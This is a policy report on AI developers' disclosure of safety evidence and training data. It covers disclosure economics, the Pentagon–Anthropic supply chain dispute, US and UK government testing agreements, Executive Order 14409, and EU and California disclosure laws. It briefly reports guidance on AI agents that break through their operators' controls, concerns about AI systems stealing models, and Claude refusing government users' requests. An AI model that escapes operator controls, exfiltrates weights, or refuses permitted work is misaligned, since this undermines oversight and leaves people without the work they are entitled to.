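| Theft and attacks | Justifies withholding security details and known weaknesses | Justifies a ban on copies, but not on inspection |
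| Personal data | Justifies withholding individual records | Justifies removing whatever the check doesn't need |
| Copyright claims | Explains silence but doesn't justify it | The same, though evidence could reach the claimants |
| Release dates | No lasting reason | Justifies a time limit |
| Investors | Explains silence about bad news but doesn't justify it | The same |

Copyright is the hardest of these problems to address, because good security at the overseer does not solve it. Developers might be more candid if a legislature barred claimants from using anything an overseer learns, but authors would reasonably object that such a rule could help companies hide infringement.

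### Why good firms also stay silent

One might expect developers with good safety evidence to publish it, and everyone else to be suspicious of developers that don't. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when this kind of reasoning holds.

Suppose the quality of each firm's safety evidence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Outsiders see the quality only if the firm publishes its evidence, and they value a firm that withholds it at the average quality of all the firms that withhold. If every firm withholds, that average is 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by publishing. The average of the remaining firms is then 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing.

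Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. Call it *c*. In AI it would include lost trade secrets, legal risk and staff time. A firm that publishes now gets *q* − *c*. If all the firms below some threshold *t* stay silent, outsiders value each of them at *t*/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*

| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | How outsiders value a silent firm |
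|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, except a firm at exactly 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Firms below 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 or more | Everyone | 0.5 |

When disclosure costs 0.2, a firm with evidence of quality 0.39 stays silent, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a firm with no good evidence. If the cost reaches 0.5, even the firm with the best evidence stays silent.

Now suppose that silence carries a penalty *p*, such as a fine or a lost contract. A silent firm gets *t*/2 − *p*, and the threshold becomes

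*t* = 2(*c* − *p*)

With a cost of 0.2, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, and a penalty of 0.2 makes every firm disclose. But when the cost is high, a small penalty has no effect because the threshold is capped at 1. At a cost of 0.8, the penalty has to exceed 0.3 before even the best firm publishes. Cutting the cost by 0.1, perhaps with a secure data room, moves the threshold as far as raising the penalty by 0.1.

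Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI. The model assumes outsiders know that the firm has the evidence, but a developer may never have run the test in question, so its silence is less suspicious. A developer that expects to be punished for bad results may also decide not to look for them.

The model also assumes that published evidence is true. If outsiders can't check it, a firm with weak evidence can claim to have strong evidence. Even honest disclosures help only if customers understand them. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that companies' reports on their models follow no common format and are hard for business customers to use.

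Disclosure is also much riskier for a developer that trained on pirated books than for one that bought licences. The first may withhold its records even if its safety work is excellent, so outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding bad safety evidence or a copyright problem. Finally, the model includes only qualities that outsiders will pay for. A customer might reject an AI system that gives wrong answers but not care whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

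### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Competition creates another problem. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins, so being more careful slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

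A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures how hostile the teams are to each other. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, and when it is high, skill matters more.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team has to choose a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. It would rather take that risk than lose if

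*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/*e* to stay ahead. If *e* = 1 and its lead Δ is 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If its lead is at least *e*, it can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know about one another. The paper's formulas give these figures:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
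|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay in front. But in the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, the race is safer when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. So the model doesn't support a general rule that rivals should know less about one another.

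The model is also very simple, with one race and one winner. Real developers learn a lot about their rivals' capabilities from released systems and public test scores, so one more published score would probably change little. News that a rival's unreleased system had suddenly improved could matter more. Training data is different because it could make a rival more capable as well as better informed. The information in the model is about capability, not safety. If developers could verify that their rivals were being careful, they might find it easier to be careful themselves. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that developers would need to agree on precautions.

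A regulator isn't in the race, so it can learn how capable each model is without telling the other developers. It could also set a minimum level of safety. If it enforced a minimum of 0.9 in the example with a lead of 0.3, the second team could gain at most 0.1 by cutting corners, so the leader could be completely safe and still win. To enforce that minimum, the regulator would need the developers' data to check how safe each model is. Developers could instead share information with one another, but this might break antitrust law.

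### Who rewards openness?

Developers also have reasons to disclose. Gertz and Kilcrease divide the market for AI into businesses, consumers, governments and the developers' own internal use, and they expect demand for safety to differ greatly among these four.

Businesses tend to be cautious because they have regulators of their own, and a hospital or power company could face lawsuits if an AI system failed. People in the industry expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue. Anthropic already earns most of its money from them, and OpenAI expects them to provide about 40% of its revenue by 2030. Governments are probably even more cautious, and they have more reason than other customers to care about a catastrophe that affects everyone. But they may ask developers to remove safeguards for military or police work. Consumers have less reason to think about harm to strangers, and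 experience with other online products suggests they rarely read the terms.

The 2025 index partly supports this. The three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. But none is a frontier developer, and Anthropic is in a middle group that averages 36. Business customers may care more about reliability and the security of their own files than about what a model was trained on. They also have few alternatives if they want one of the most capable models.

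Insurers could make developers lose money by withholding data. Some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they can't estimate the risks. If an insurer covered only customers whose AI supplier had passed an audit, a supplier that refused one would lose sales. But the market for AI-specific insurance is still small, and courts have not settled who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

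Reputation seems to have a limited effect on disclosure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, score in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. Developers can also improve their reputation by inviting outside evaluators, although this is less convincing when the developer decides what the evaluators may publish.

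A developer may also disclose more, hoping to avoid a stricter law. It is difficult to tell how often this happens. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on the index than those that didn't, but mostly because they said more about topics such as their usage policies. They may also have been more open before they signed. For many of the topics on which companies disclose least, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to increase disclosure.

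Developers have the weakest market incentives to share data about models they use only internally, for example to write code for the next model. No customers ask for evidence, and no public release attracts outside testers. The developer may also spend less on safeguards because it assumes no outsider will ever use the model, and weaker safeguards would make a leak more dangerous. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend requiring developers to tell the government about certain severe risks, particularly those from internal models.

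## What do governments want from developers, and what have testing agreements given them?

A duty to tell the government about severe risks would help only if the government used the reports for oversight. But governments also buy AI models, share secrets with their own country's developers and support those developers against foreign rivals. An official who finds a serious flaw in a model may work for a government that has just begun to rely on it.

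### What the US, the UK and the EU want

The US government has the most reason to protect frontier developers, because most of them are American. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "pro-innovation". CAISI's tests partly serve the aim of protecting American developers. NIST expects its agreements with developers to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition" as well as the models' risks.

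Britain has fewer developers to protect, but its government wants AI companies to invest in the country and help run public services. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The same month, it signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute therefore tests models from a company that other parts of the government hope to work with.

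The EU's aims are broader. Article 1 of the AI Act lists the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights alongside support for innovation. This gives the AI Office reason to ask about problems such as discrimination, which fall outside CAISI's focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Office can also demand information by law, whereas CAISI and UK AISI have to ask for it. The Act does not apply to AI that serves only military or national security purposes, so the Office has no authority over contracts like the one the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed.

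### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon later wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two of these uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that today's models are not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

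On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth issued the formal decision four days later, under two laws. This designation lets the Pentagon bar a company's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

Anthropic challenged the decision under each law in a separate court and won one of the two cases. In August, a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation", Kelley reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge found the decision invalid under the first law and found that the government had punished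 Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The newsletter Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) reports that her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to bar military contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision under the second law by two votes to one. The two courts differed mainly over whether the supplier must intend harm. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the second law's definition of a supply chain risk, which covers sabotage and "maliciously" adding unwanted functions, but also the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority decided that this law does not require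 a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought it did.

The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract let the Pentagon use Claude in a military operation already under way overseas. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused a request during an operation. The Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government's version of Claude after delivery. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send out updates.

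A military buyer needs to know what a tool will refuse to do. But practically every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests and then updates them, so the Pentagon could find a similar risk in almost any frontier model. Anthropic differed from other developers because it rejected a contract term. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting that term, not because the company supports stricter regulation of AI.

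Even so, the case gives developers a reason to say less about their models. The court quoted Anthropic's executives on how the company trains Claude to follow a set of principles. Foretek reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) that a think tank supporting the Pentagon has cited the company's warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising their disputes with the Pentagon. In Verrecchia's model of disclosure, if the case raised the cost of publishing from 0.2 to 0.3, firms with a quality of up to 0.6 would stay silent, instead of up to 0.4.

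In October, 17 former national security officials warned the court that developers may be reluctant to build safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any it dislikes. According to MeriTalk, they also accused the Pentagon of finding reasons for its decision after announcing it.

Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then, so the Pentagon could continue to exclude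 Claude.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. By 1 May 2026, it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. On 5 May, NIST announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so the government was already a customer of xAI and Google when it announced the tests.

The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, also reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June. It lifted them on 30 June. A developer that shows CAISI a model's weaknesses is therefore showing them to a department that can restrict its sales.

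### The director who lasted four days

Collin Burns, who had worked for Anthropic, became director of CAISI in April 2026, and the White House forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House did so once it realised where he had worked. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, citing The Hill, also attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic.

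CAISI could have addressed concerns about Burns's ties to Anthropic by keeping him out of decisions about the company. Those concerns are reasonable, because a developer's former employee who runs the office that tests its models might favour his old colleagues or hope to work with them again. But a strict ban on industry experience would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. The administration also had no general objection to industry ties, since it had earlier put two venture capitalists, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, in charge of AI policy.

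Burns lost the job less than two months after Hegseth's decision against Anthropic, so the dispute probably played a part. But nobody knows whether the White House would have kept a director who had worked for OpenAI or Google.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* quotes an official saying the appointment was "always intended to be temporary". NIST's director has since run CAISI alongside his own agency, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

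Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

CAISI needs the money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Pentagon's four contracts from 2025 could be worth a total of 80 times CAISI's annual budget, although they may run for several years.

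### What CAISI and UK AISI get from developers

CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two in August 2024, and three more followed in May 2026. The table compares what NIST said about them.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
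| Access to models | Before and after release | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Purpose | Research on abilities, risks and ways to reduce them | Testing for national security, and research |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Publication of results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The 2024 agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It had also completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements.

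Access to models without their usual safeguards is probably the most valuable part of these agreements for CAISI. But a low score from such a model still doesn't show whether the developer filtered the training data or merely suppressed what the model had learned.

*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose the details of the May agreements, so they could cover more than NIST announced. The agreements probably do not give CAISI regular access to training data, since Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators rarely, if ever, received it.

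The public now sees very little of CAISI's work and cannot read how developers' models did in its recent tests. In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing, according to the Associated Press. It still publishes advice for developers. In October, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break through their operators' controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include using independent outside auditors and carrying out a structured risk assessment before a developer starts a training run.

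UK AISI has more money than the American centre and publishes more. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, calls it far larger and more powerful. In December 2025 it published a summary of its test results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Developers have given UK AISI early access to models and let it examine their safety classifiers. No developer is publicly known to have let it search the training data of a frontier model. UK AISI's published findings about training data come from other sources, such as the poisoning study, for which the researchers trained their own models, and its work on open-weight protein models.

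### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that added a second route for testing, in which the NSA, an intelligence agency, has the central role. He had planned to sign it in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

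*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

Developers take part voluntarily. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, might use the model to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals exploit them with a similar model.

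Under the order, the government's access should come with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and safeguards against leaks by insiders. These terms address one of the developers' better reasons for withholding information, the fear of losing trade secrets. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just over the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues propose for an outside evaluation. Fourteen days would have allowed only 10 working days, and 90 days about 64. However, 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offers the government a week also complies. Testers may have some extra time before the general release, because the period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, not to the public.

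The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model could be very good at designing pathogens and still fall below the threshold. The order does not mention training data or require anyone to publish results, and it sets no consequences for a developer that releases a model after worrying test results. It also doesn't mention CAISI, although the commerce secretary has a consulting role through NIST's director.

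Another part of the order tells Homeland Security to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This is a sensible use of a powerful model, but it means the government wants to use and distribute the same models it tests. If testers found a problem, officials would have to weigh it against the benefits of deploying the model quickly.

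Some doubt that the process is voluntary in practice. Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system in the title of *The Many Open Questions*. The order gives the government no power to block a release, but a developer might hesitate to refuse a request from a government that could exclude it from military contracts or restrict its exports. Both happened to Anthropic in the first half of 2026, for reasons unrelated to the order, and other developers will have noticed.

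### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these tests on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

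Constantin explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the benchmark and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. The White House has chosen not to publish it. Constantin also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people who said these companies had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen only an early or incomplete version.

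Smaller developers have more to complain about. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), critics say the government may be deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. A company that knows the rules can prepare for a test while it is still training a model. Companies outside the process have to decide whether to join without having read the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

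The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed open questions about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban could be a serious problem for UK AISI, which depends on early access to American models. In 2024, the US institute planned to work closely with its British partner when giving Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety, but NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements doesn't mention Britain.

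On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House Accord, a separate voluntary pact, and set dates for some of its controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Does the testing have to be secret?

Some government testing needs to be secret, to keep the questions out of training data and to protect intelligence sources. Keeping the threshold secret may also be justified, because a developer that knew it could adjust a model to score just below it. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a power grid would also help anyone who wanted to do the same. Car safety testing, which the Associated Press compares with AI testing, doesn't carry this risk. A federal agency crashes cars and publishes the results, but knowing how a car performs in a crash test doesn't help anyone cause an accident.

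Confidentiality may also get the government more information. A developer is more likely to hand over a model without safeguards if a bad result won't be made public right away. Voluntary agreements also let CAISI start testing without waiting for Congress to pass a law, and they let it change the tests as models improve.

The main objection is that nobody outside can then hold the government to account. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such importance "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Suppose the NSA finds that a model can attack the power grid, and the developer releases it a month later. The public would not know whether the developer had fixed the problem, whether the government had objected, or whether officials had kept quiet because they wanted to use the model. Secrecy could also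 hide unfair treatment of a developer. If officials prolonged a test because a company had criticised the president, its competitors and customers could not tell.

Secret tests can also contain serious faults, as FrontierMath did, and even fewer people can check a classified benchmark. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but officials decide what to share.

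These arguments for secrecy apply to the questions, the threshold and the details of an attack, but not to most of what a framework would normally contain, such as who can take part, how the government chooses trusted partners, how long a test lasts and what happens after a bad result. The White House could publish all of that without revealing any questions. It could also publish how many models were tested and how many reached the threshold, as long as there were enough models that the numbers didn't identify a particular one.

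When testing is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can decline to take part. Outsiders can treat its absence as a warning only if they know who did take part. Publishing the names of participants would make refusing more embarrassing and would do almost no harm to security.

Neither developers nor governments have much reason to push for this kind of openness. Without it, developers avoid bad publicity and officials avoid questions about what they knew. Their interests conflict on other matters, as the table shows.

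| Issue | Developers | Governments | The public | Who agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of models | Want to protect their weights and methods | Want to keep them from foreign states and criminals | Is safer if models stay secure | All three |
| Cyberattacks | Want to avoid damage and blame | Want early access to find and fix software flaws | Is safer if flaws get fixed, but needs to hear about attacks | Developers and governments, mostly |
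| Delay before release | Lose sales while they wait | Want time to test, but also want to use new models soon | Benefits from thorough tests and from useful models | Nobody fully |
| Limits on military use and surveillance | Differ: some want limits, others accept the government's terms | Want few limits on lawful uses | Is divided, and seldom sees the contracts | Depends on the developer |
| Liability for harm | Want to limit what they owe | Want suppliers to pay as customers, but may want to shield them as promoters | Wants compensation and careful developers | Developers and governments, at times |
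| Publication of test results | Want to publish good results and withhold bad ones | Want to protect threat data and avoid embarrassment | Needs enough information to judge both | Developers and governments, often against the public |
| Publication of the rules for testing | Gain an advantage if they know the rules and rivals don't | Keep more freedom to decide case by case | Needs the rules to tell whether officials are fair | Large developers and governments, often against the public |

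## What can the law make developers disclose?

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer decides what to hand over. Laws in the EU and California remove some of that choice, as will a New York law that takes effect in January 2027. Their rules on training data mostly require developers to publish short summaries. The EU's regulator can also demand much more in private, while California and New York have focused on requiring reports of serious incidents.

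### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. *Recital 107* in the Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives some idea of how much detail is required. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Copyright holders and others should be able to use it to enforce their rights, while developers keep their trade secrets.

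Developers have to summarize their training data in a template that the AI Office published in July 2025. They state what kinds of data they used, such as text or video, and how much. As PYMNTS explains, they also list public and private datasets and the 10% of scraped domains that supplied the most data. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) notes that the duty covers open-source models too. A developer that keeps training a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is important.

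In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future criticizes the template for accepting broad ranges for the size and composition of the data, where the group had proposed exact figures. The list of domains also leaves out most websites. A developer that scraped a million sites would have to name 100,000, and the owners of the other 900,000, many of them small publishers, could not tell from the summary whether the developer had used their work.

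The AI Office can verify that a developer has filled in the disclosure template correctly, but it won't check the training data for particular works, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. An author who suspects a developer of training on their work has to prove it in a national court.

### What the AI Office can demand

Article 53 also requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI of the Act lists what this must cover, including where the training data came from, how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered it, and how much computing power the training used. The Act classes the most capable models, which could cause harm on a large scale, as having "systemic risk". Their developers must also document their evaluation methods and results. Open-source developers are exempt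 from the documentation duty unless their model has systemic risk.

The AI Office can therefore find out how a developer's filter for hazardous text worked, which no frontier developer had described precisely in public, according to O'Brien and colleagues. But the documentation only describes the data, so the Office has to trust the description or ask for more information.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can also request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline and warn of possible fines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Article 91 might let the Commission request a random sample of the dataset or the results of a search for particular text, but there is no publicly known case of it doing either.

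If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the law firm CMS, a draft of the detailed rules let the Commission require access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. That would give it a legal right to white-box access, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. CMS's list doesn't mention training data, so the Commission would presumably have to request that under Article 91.

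The Commission can order a developer to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation.

These powers and duties did not all begin at once.

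| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of newly released models had to keep documentation and publish a summary |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission could demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
| 10 August 2026 | Detailed rules on evaluations and fines came into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |

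For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest possible fine would be €600 million, less than half of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. A developer with a similar history could lose more by naming its sources than by refusing, at least if a single fine ended the matter. The fine is a much stronger incentive to disclose for a developer that bought its data legally and only wants to hide its methods.

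### Who published a summary?

For the first year, developers had to publish summaries of their training data, but the Commission could not fine them. Seven months into that year, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported on compliance in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They had built a framework for grading the summaries but could find only five, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, whose summary got top marks throughout. The fifth, Microsoft's summary for its Phi model, failed.

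OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. Some companies had written a paragraph or two about training data elsewhere, which Blankvoort and colleagues considered nowhere near enough. They argue that if small teams can complete the template, a rich company can too. The argument is convincing about the work involved. But a frontier developer that summarises its data may help its competitors or the people suing it, a risk that a team doesn't add to if it already publishes its data.

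The companies' likely defence is about timing. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that developers were taking advantage of a legal grey area, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rule. Developers still had to comply for newer models, but the Act gives them until August 2027 for older ones. Maynard, who checked in July 2026 for a personal blog, thinks this transition period explains much of the pattern. However, he also found no completed template for Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in 2026 and so doesn't qualify for the later deadline.

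Some of these companies had also promised to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes three large developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to publishing an adequate summary, and then released new models without one.

Many more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, where Blankvoort is a visiting researcher, counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It estimated that another 20 models should have had one, excluding those with a 2027 deadline, so about two-thirds of the models that needed a summary had one. The increase from five is some evidence that the prospect of fines persuaded developers who had ignored the duty to comply, although the two searches may not have been equally thorough and companies released new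 models in between.

### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. (Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on the 26th.)

The Commission's requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside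 advice on safety.

The question about outside evaluators could be especially useful. Developers' contracts with evaluators are usually confidential, so the AI Office may now be the only body that can compare what several companies allow evaluators to do. But the replies go to the Commission, and the public may never see them.

In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests for information, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She called the requests binding, though the documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies have a legal duty to answer, but the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering. A developer could therefore gain some time by ignoring the first request, though a misleading reply would be riskier.

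On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and the Commission had not announced any fines.

### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 has required a similar public summary since 1 January 2026. It applies to any generative AI system that Californians can use, apart from a few exemptions such as systems for national security. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that a summary must address. They include:

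- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how many data points they contain, which the developer may give as a range
- whether they include copyrighted works or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- whether it used synthetic data

A developer can answer several of these in a sentence. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that someone who wants to know whether a developer trained on one of their drawings will at best find a dataset's name and collection period to follow up on.

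California's law has no penalties of its own. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can enforce it only through the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI and Anthropic both published summaries anyway, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and asked the court to block it. One of its arguments was that the details of its datasets are trade secrets, which are a form of property. If the state forces a company to publish them, it destroys their value, and the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when a government takes property. The law also covers systems that developers released before it passed, so they could not have taken the duty into account when they built them.

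Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had written in general terms about the AI industry and had not shown what was unusual about its own data. He also said that a company could still sue for compensation if the law took its property, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. A developer that described its data to the court in more detail, perhaps under seal, might do better.

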